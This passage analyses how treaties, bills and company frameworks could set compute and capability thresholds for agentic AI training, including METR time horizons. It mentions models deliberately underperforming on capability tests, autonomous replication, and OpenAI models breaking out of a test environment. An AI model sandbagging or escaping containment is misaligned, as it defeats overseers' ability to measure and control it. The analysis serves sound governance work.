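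A research ban is harder to verify than a compute limit because researchers can develop new ideas without a data center. The draft relies largely on monitoring researchers and protecting whistleblowers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be developing a different kind of AI, which would be harder to detect. Declared training runs provide another check, because a technique missing from the whitelist would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

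### Describing forbidden research

In his 2024 essay *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers how a government might ban research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems more capable in general than humanity. He suggests three possible offenses: writing an AGI, conspiring to write one, and paying someone whose job description mentions making one.

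Benson-Tilsen accepts that AGI is hard to define but doubts that this rules out a ban. Courts already decide murder cases by asking what the killer intended and believed. He also assumes that if a company were founded to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city, the authorities would close it well before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if its staff had done only theoretical work. A ban that people could evade might still slow research, because most researchers want to publish and want society's approval.

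A rule based on intent can catch some developers who relabel their methods, because internal messages can reveal a project's purpose whatever the method is called. It works less well against a company that only wants to sell a better coding agent and gives no thought to superintelligence. The draft treaty avoids this problem for compute by assuming that any unauthorized training beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, but it makes no such assumption about research.

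In later comments on the treaty, Benson-Tilsen summarized the research ban as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research. He offered several candidate rules, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones:

- Researchers must declare a specific task, which cannot be as broad as predicting text.
- Nobody may run searches over "very algorithmically rich spaces" or greatly speed up existing searches.
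- Researchers must show, by removing parts of a system, that it depends on knowledge of its field.
- The ban covers any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field.
- The ban covers any system that testers can get to do certain listed things.
- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to their field.

Golubev and colleagues' bug-repair experiment shows how differently these rules would treat the same agentic training. Repairing software is a specific task, so the experiment passes the first rule. It probably fails the fourth, because the same training loop works on any task whose results a computer can check. The rule on search might or might not allow it. The model learns by trying out changes to programs, and the space of possible programs is among the richest in algorithms, but the experiment explores only a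 small part of it. The fifth rule is a capability-based trigger, so a developer or a model could evade it by underperforming.

Benson-Tilsen also worried that the committee would face strong pressure to loosen the ban and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. He asked for examples of institutions that had developed unclear policies well under such pressure. One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details of the draft's article on research and might spend a couple of months on them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. MIRI's governance blog lists posts up to September 2026, including several on verifying how chips are used, but none has a title about the definition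 of banned research.

The consensus rule partly addresses the worry about pressure, because lobbying in one country could not by itself change the treaty's text. But the division could also loosen the ban by interpreting a category narrowly, and that interpretation would take effect unless the United States or China vetoed it.

### What would make the limits obsolete

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that continued progress in algorithms would defeat the compute limits, eventually making even consumer computers dangerous. If algorithms improved threefold each year, an undeclared run of 10^22 FLOP could match a 10^24 FLOP run of today in a little over four years. At the rate suggested in MIRI's December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, this would take less than 14 months. The compute limits can therefore remain effective only as long as the research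 ban works.

They name two other threats: a different kind of AI that needs little compute, and models that gain ability from heavy computation at the time of use. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined the second threat as part of a MIRI fellowship. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with about ten times as much compute. (Ruiloba Portilla describes the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.) Returns also diminished as models used more tokens, so a small model could not keep catching up by using more of them.

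Ruiloba Portilla worries more about developers using this computation to produce training data. The cost of running one standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which suggests that good examples for post-training are becoming very cheap to generate.

Limits on training would also not be enough once models could do AI research themselves, because governments would then have to control how people used existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have this ability. That judgment has quickly become outdated, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers.

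### Does a separate post-training limit catch agents?

In the earlier AI Act example, 500 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion parameters used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a company gives the same training to an open model of that size, which another developer trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty. The new total of 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the European and the American thresholds. If a treaty limited only the total to 10^24 FLOP, the model would already be over the limit, so the treaty would have to either forbid all further training of old models like this one, including small safety fixes, or exempt them. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would stop the company at the 42nd step.

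For existing models, a separate limit therefore catches agentic training much better than a limit on total compute does. But it still measures compute, and the same training takes less compute on some models than on others. The open model gpt-oss-120b also took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. The same 500 steps would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the treaty would allow with approval. Conversely, the limit would stop a company from using 2 × 10^23 FLOP to teach an old model a new language, even though that isn't agentic training.

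The company with the larger model could also switch to rejection fine-tuning. If it trained on only the best tenth of the attempts, the learning would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. Generating all the attempts would take another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues do not specify whether that counts toward the limit. The company could call the generation ordinary use of an existing model, which the treaty permits. The European Commission's rule would close this gap because it counts discarded samples.

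A separate limit on post-training is easier to evade when a developer trains a new model. The draft counts reinforcement learning as pre-training if it happens before the model is adapted to a particular task or field. A developer could therefore move some agentic training earlier, call it pre-training and face only the limit on the total. This would not work with an old model, because the draft treats all its further training as post-training.

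For a declaration duty, the 10^22 threshold is more useful than the 10^23 limit. It applies to post-training as a separate run, so the company would have to declare its plans in all three agentic versions of the example. Inspectors would then see the tasks and rewards before training began. The company could still avoid declaring by dividing the work into runs of less than 10^22 FLOP each. A drafter who borrowed this threshold could close that loophole by adding together successive runs on the same model.

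## Two tiered proposals that combine compute with abilities

Under the draft treaty, compute alone determines which training runs a developer must declare. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a research organization in Washington, sort AI systems into tiers using both compute and what a system can do. Developers must register training in the middle tiers and get permission for it in the higher ones.

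### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre published the essay through the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability, which he calls intelligence. The essay's *Appendixes* define the three properties:

- A system has strong autonomy if it performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
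- A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks its developer did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

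The number of strong properties sets the tier, and a separate compute limit applies to every system.

| Tier | Strong properties | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | None | None |
| RT-1 | One | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controls such as a permanent kill switch |
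| RT-4 | Any number, above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second of inference | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Under this scheme, agentic training alone can change a developer's duties. A model like o3 is in RT-2 if it only answers questions, because it is general and intelligent. If its developer trains it to carry out long tasks on its own, it moves to RT-3, and the developer needs approval instead of only having to register. Under the European and Californian rules, the same training affects the trigger mainly by adding compute.

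The tier system counts properties without weighting them, so it groups some systems oddly. MuZero is in RT-2 alongside o3, although the European Commission would not treat a model trained only to play games as general-purpose. An expert-level self-driving car is also in RT-2. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but the table has no rule for such cases.

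### Safe harbors for narrow, weak and passive systems

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he proposes stricter liability in the meantime. Anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it does, even without being at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is narrow, weak or passive, or that it is safe and controllable.

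The *Appendixes* define a narrow system as one specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive system has very little ability to act or complete complex multi-step tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A developer who claims that a system is narrow or passive must support the claim with a safety case and have an agency or accredited auditor approve it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but it also gives them a reason to make a system look weak. Only one of the three properties has to appear weak for the claim to succeed.

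A developer can also avoid the stricter liability by using little compute, and credible estimates are enough to show this. The cutoff would be at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10^26 FLOP for training. A small agent with all three properties could therefore need approval under RT-3 before training and still avoid the stricter liability.

### Counting every computation that mattered

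Apart from the tiers, Aguirre would require developers to report the compute of any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. About 1,000 H100 chips, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, run at that speed and would take 116 days to perform 10^25 operations. The reporting requirement applies regardless of the model's abilities, so a developer might have to declare a model because of its compute, its properties, or both. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends the same structure to the US Senate, with several thresholds, any one of which is sufficient.

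The accounting method works backward from one output of a model and includes every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. Aguirre calls these computations together the compute causal graph. The graph covers the computation that produced the output, the training of the model, the preparation of its data, and the training of any other model that produced some of that data. The tracing continues from model to model and stops where a person has significantly changed the input.

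This closes the distillation gap in the European rules. In the earlier example, the student trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would have a total of at least 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

Aguirre does not discuss merged models, but his definition determines how to count their compute. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One uses another 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.5 × 10^24, and someone then averages the two sets of weights. All three training runs count because each influenced the merged model, but the shared base run counts only once. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which passes the reporting threshold even though neither parent model did.

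The definition also covers the failed attempts in rejection fine-tuning. A computer tests and discards them, and would have added them to the training data if they had passed. Aguirre makes an exception for trial models that a person decides to discard.

The method's weakness is that it counts all of a teacher model's compute, however little of the model's output is used. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a small model on 1,000 answers from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would inherit the entire 10^26 and have to report. Web text causes a similar problem, because much of it now comes from AI models and developers cannot trace which ones. The Commission avoids this by excluding publicly accessible synthetic data. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could pay people to rewrite the 1,000 answers. If the changes were "significant", a term the definition does not explain, the teacher's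 compute would no longer count towards the total.

Developers would also need figures that their competitors keep secret. Aguirre would accept good-faith quarterly estimates at first and later require cryptographic proof of the compute behind each output. He cites guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as an alternative that is less precise and counts less compute.

Algorithmic progress would weaken these limits as well. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He accepts that regulators may have to lower the caps or replace them with rules based on risk or capability.

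### The Center for AI Policy's concern levels

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as a model for Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. The Act would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and define four levels of concern.

| Level | Condition | Main duty |
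|---|---|---|
| Low | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, at least 10^24 FLOP and no higher level applies | Register the training plan and test monthly |
| High | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
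| Extremely high | Agency to define within 12 months | Agency to set deployment rules within 30 months |

The compute figures are starting points for applying definitions based on capability. During training, if a medium-concern model scores 80% on any benchmark in a statutory list, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report it and stop training. Compute is thus the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and a capability test is the second.

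How well this works for agents depends on which benchmarks are on the list. Even if the list included the software benchmark DeepSWE, Xiaomi's reinforcement learning would not have met the condition, because its larger model finished with a score of 72.6.

The phrase "final training run" may leave a larger gap because a developer could argue, as with the original New York law, that it covers only the last stage. The agentic stage in the earlier gpt-oss-120b example used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so on this reading the resulting agent would begin at the low level, no matter how much compute went into the base model.

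The registered plan must state who is training the model, where, for what purpose and with how much compute. It must also give the model's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz finds strange to request before training starts. The agency could learn from the stated purpose that the developer intends to build an agent, but the plan does not have to describe the training method.

High-concern systems need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment. The training permit covers a particular system, and a developer must apply again to add features. Agentic training that lets a chatbot operate a computer would probably count as adding a feature. Mowshowitz considers the term "feature" too vague and worries that it might extend to software built around a model.

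### Understated scores

The bill would make it a misdemeanor to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to reduce regulatory scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison and a fine. The American laws discussed earlier do not address underperformance directly. Mowshowitz thinks the offense should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application, or worse. Knowingly making false statements on an application is already a felony under the bill, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. A developer who trained a model to fail a test would risk a much lighter sentence than one who let it pass and reported a false score.

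Because the offense requires intent, it would not apply to a developer who made little effort to find the model's best performance, and it could hardly apply if the model held back on its own. A prosecutor would also have to distinguish sabotage from ordinary choices about tools, prompts and the number of attempts.

### The short form for narrow systems

Developers of some specialized systems could file a form of less than two pages instead of a full permit application. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objects that eligibility seems to depend on a system's purpose, although the danger depends on its capabilities. He could accept the form for small jobs such as fine-tuning an existing model to make recommendations.

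Jules Robins, a reader who examined the bill at Mowshowitz's request, saw a potentially huge loophole here. A model built for a narrow task may need broad abilities to do it well. Predicting supply and demand, for example, might require forecasting events around the world. Mowshowitz doubted that the stated purpose would excuse a developer from much, but agreed that regulators should watch for this.

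The treatment of narrow systems also caused a public dispute. Neil Chilson's article in Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, complained that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz thinks each side is partly right, since a developer who uses the short form still has to file something.

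The Center for AI Policy's (2025) next model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, plainly exempts narrow AI with limited applications. It also exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for a single run of 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's cap. On the same assumption, the 2024 bill's medium level began at about $1 million.

### Discretion and the power to tighten

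Mowshowitz found the 2024 bill thoughtful and supported its basic plan to increase oversight as capabilities grow, but he thought its threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low. He was also uneasy about how much discretion the bill gives the agency. Permit decisions depend on scores for factors such as the applicant's reputation, and no fixed standard guarantees approval. An applicant could spend heavily on preparation without knowing what would be enough, and officials could favor companies they liked. He saw no easy alternative, because a developer who wants to evade precise technical rules can usually find a way.

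The agency could revise the definitions. The bill expressly states that Congress intends to delegate these policy judgments, which would help the agency in court under the major questions doctrine. Chilson called the arrangement a one-way ratchet because the agency could tighten rules far more easily than loosen them. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

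Another clause would let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a registration threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^23, a smaller difference than the error the European Commission allows in compute estimates. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the bill against Chilson, agreed with him on this point and would delete the clause.

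### A weather model and a software agent

A weather model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might forecast better than human experts but take no actions. Under Aguirre's scheme, it would be strong only in intelligence, so it would belong in RT-1 and its developer would have nothing to declare before training. Under the 2024 bill, it would start at the medium level because its training compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The short form replaces a permit application, which only high-concern systems need, so it is unclear whether the form would also exempt the developer from registration and monthly tests. Green-Lowe's reply implies that it would.

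The software agent is the model from the treaty example, which a company builds by adding 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of agentic training to an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The bill puts it at the medium level even if only the agentic training counts. It becomes high-concern if it reaches 80% on a listed benchmark or the agency decides it has a dangerous capability.

Under Aguirre's scheme, the total, 6.2 × 10^24, is below the compute threshold for reporting. Suppose the agent repairs software expertly but is mediocre at most other things. It is general but does not have strong intelligence. If its autonomy is strong, it belongs in RT-2, and the company must register before training. Otherwise it belongs in RT-1, which does not require registration.

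Aguirre's definition does not settle which tier is right. The agent might issue 200 commands alone and then wait for an engineer to approve the finished repair. The definition doesn't specify whether one approval at the end is "significant" oversight, or how many steps make a task "many-step". It also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, but how easy that is depends on who is trying. Xiaomi's $2.6 million of reinforcement learning is affordable for a large company but not for a hobbyist. Aguirre leaves it to companies, nonprofits and government agencies to develop standards for these terms.

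The duty to register applies before the agent exists, so the regulator could not test it in time and would have to rely on the company's plans. The clearest sign of future autonomy in those plans is agentic training. In practice, this part of Aguirre's capability-based trigger would therefore work much like a method-based one, and a company could try to avoid it by relabeling the training.

The 2024 bill is no more precise about autonomy. Its definition of medium concern mentions "fully autonomous artificial agents" as an example of a threat, and its criteria for deployment permits include the danger that a system could survive, replicate or spread on its own. An agent that does office work for weeks but cannot copy itself might belong at either the medium or the high level. AI companies have tried to set more exact autonomy thresholds for their own models, and the new agency could adopt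 similar ones by regulation. But if its first definition covered harmless office software, the ratchet would make that definition hard to narrow.

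## Company capability thresholds and the measurement of autonomy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions that go with them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that build on these frameworks. An agency that wanted a capability-based trigger for agents would probably start from the frameworks' wording. But all three companies have dropped or demoted their thresholds for autonomous operation as such, in favor of thresholds for AI research.

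### What the thresholds now cover

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help were grounds for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint, which a model reached by doing software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint triggered further evaluation but no automatic safeguards. A separate threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

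Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, uses a different test for AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

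The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's safety goals, and published risk reports that outsiders may review. Crossing the research threshold therefore seems to require Anthropic to justify its work more than to stop it. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and outside reviewers can disagree publicly but cannot overrule it.

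OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement instead. A model reaches the High level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations, and senior management decides.

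Autonomous replication is now a "research category", as The Decoder reported when the framework came out, and so is sandbagging. OpenAI studies these risks but has set no High or Critical level for them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the EU. The second document has a risk tier for loss of control, so a concern close to autonomy has returned in the document written to comply with the law.

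Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company removed it in February 2025. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* had separate "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research and for misalignment. One of the research levels covered a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, explains that the April 2026 update merged research and misalignment into one domain and added another set of levels to monitor. It calls the update an improvement but says that the governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgment. According to ConductAtlas, which summarizes company policies,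 a corporate governance body must approve a safety case for a model with a critical capability before its general release.

These thresholds would work poorly as a trigger for declaring agentic training. They could miss an agent that runs a small business for weeks or moves money between accounts, because such an agent need not speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold also describes the pace of a whole company's progress, which nobody can attribute to one training run and which becomes visible only after months of results. The older question about an entry-level researcher was vague, but testers could at least apply it to a particular model.

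### When a company decides whether it has crossed

OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for cybersecurity when its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the incident had met the Critical definition, and the published text is consistent with either answer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it had not, OpenAI owed the public an explanation of how the threshold worked. Another view was that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

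OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard for a statute because a developer that tests poorly would have to declare, whereas it could avoid declaring under a rule that required proof of the capability.

The research thresholds get less outside scrutiny than the cyber ones. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that, according to the published safety documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organizations tested biological risks, cyber abilities and sandbagging, but not self-improvement. The essay also criticizes the framework for not defining a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that a Critical model would need. It argues that independent bodies should make the decision.

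### The time horizon, step by step

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, developed the best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long people take to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement procedure.

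METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so successes in one hour and four hours count as two hours. For some tasks, it has only an expert's estimate of the time needed.

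It then gives the model the same tasks, with tools for working on a computer, and runs each task six times. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time, which can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of five hours and k = 1. It has a 20% chance on a task that takes people 20 hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only an hour and a quarter. A law that used a two-hour horizon as a trigger would cover this model at 50% reliability and miss it at 80%, so the reliability has to be in the text.

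The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

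| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | about 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about one working week | |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row reflects an update METR published on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits The Information for both the figure and an estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months. METR changed its task set during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

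### How much weight the figures can bear

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

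The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12.5 times the bottom. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need 13 months to improve by that factor. If a drafter had set the trigger at eight hours in early 2026, the best estimate would have been above the trigger and the lower end of the interval well below it. A developer could then have cited the lower end to argue that its model had not met the trigger.

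Time horizon estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. A correction of that size could have moved a model measured at 9.5 hours below an eight-hour trigger without any change in the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far the results depend on METR's human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore more robust than any single model's estimated horizon, but a declaration duty has to be applied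 to one model at a time.

If a regulator set tiers at equal multiples, such as 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, the steps between them would be very unequal in difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30.

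Most of the limits METR lists concern what its tasks leave out. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not a colleague who already knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people grade their work as a whole. For its November update, METR tested models on some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

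Data from inside companies shows the same kind of large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons with the length of real research tasks on which the same models succeed 80% of the time. The METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's, though they are extrapolated from a general capability index, so extrapolation error may explain part of the gap. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with a 33-hour METR horizon would succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI research tasks about one hour long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

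This objection is stronger against forecasts about jobs than against a trigger for dangerous agents. Breaking into a computer network is closer to METR's clean tasks than to office work, because the attacker soon learns whether each step has succeeded. A time horizon measured only on cybersecurity tasks might therefore track the danger of such attacks fairly well. For harms that depend on judgment, such as a long fraud campaign, the horizon probably overstates what an agent can do.

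### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's current threshold had its first serious test in the fall of 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

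METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

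METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The 80% figure matters for the second condition in Anthropic's threshold. If AI produced 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of two. Whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it depends on the threshold's wording, and the answer could affect billions of dollars if a statute used the same words.

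People with much the same evidence reached different answers. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called a factor of two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, thinks the company has already crossed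 it.

The public can't check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of access but wants Congress to obtain the full report. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have examined the removed evidence.

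Internal opinion is a weak substitute for such data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the company's survey of how staff used its models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

Even with better evidence, a trigger based on research speed could not give notice of a particular training run, because the company would already have trained the models responsible by the time anyone could show that progress had doubled. The measure could still justify company-wide reporting from then on, and lawmakers are considering bans with similar wording, such as "greatly accelerate".

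### One model, two scores

Even on a test with exact scoring, the same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on the setup. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified the perfect score.

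With a trigger at 80%, OpenAI would have to declare GPT-6.2 Astra under the adapted setup but not under the standard one. Which company looks more advanced also depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% under the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and one point below the trigger.

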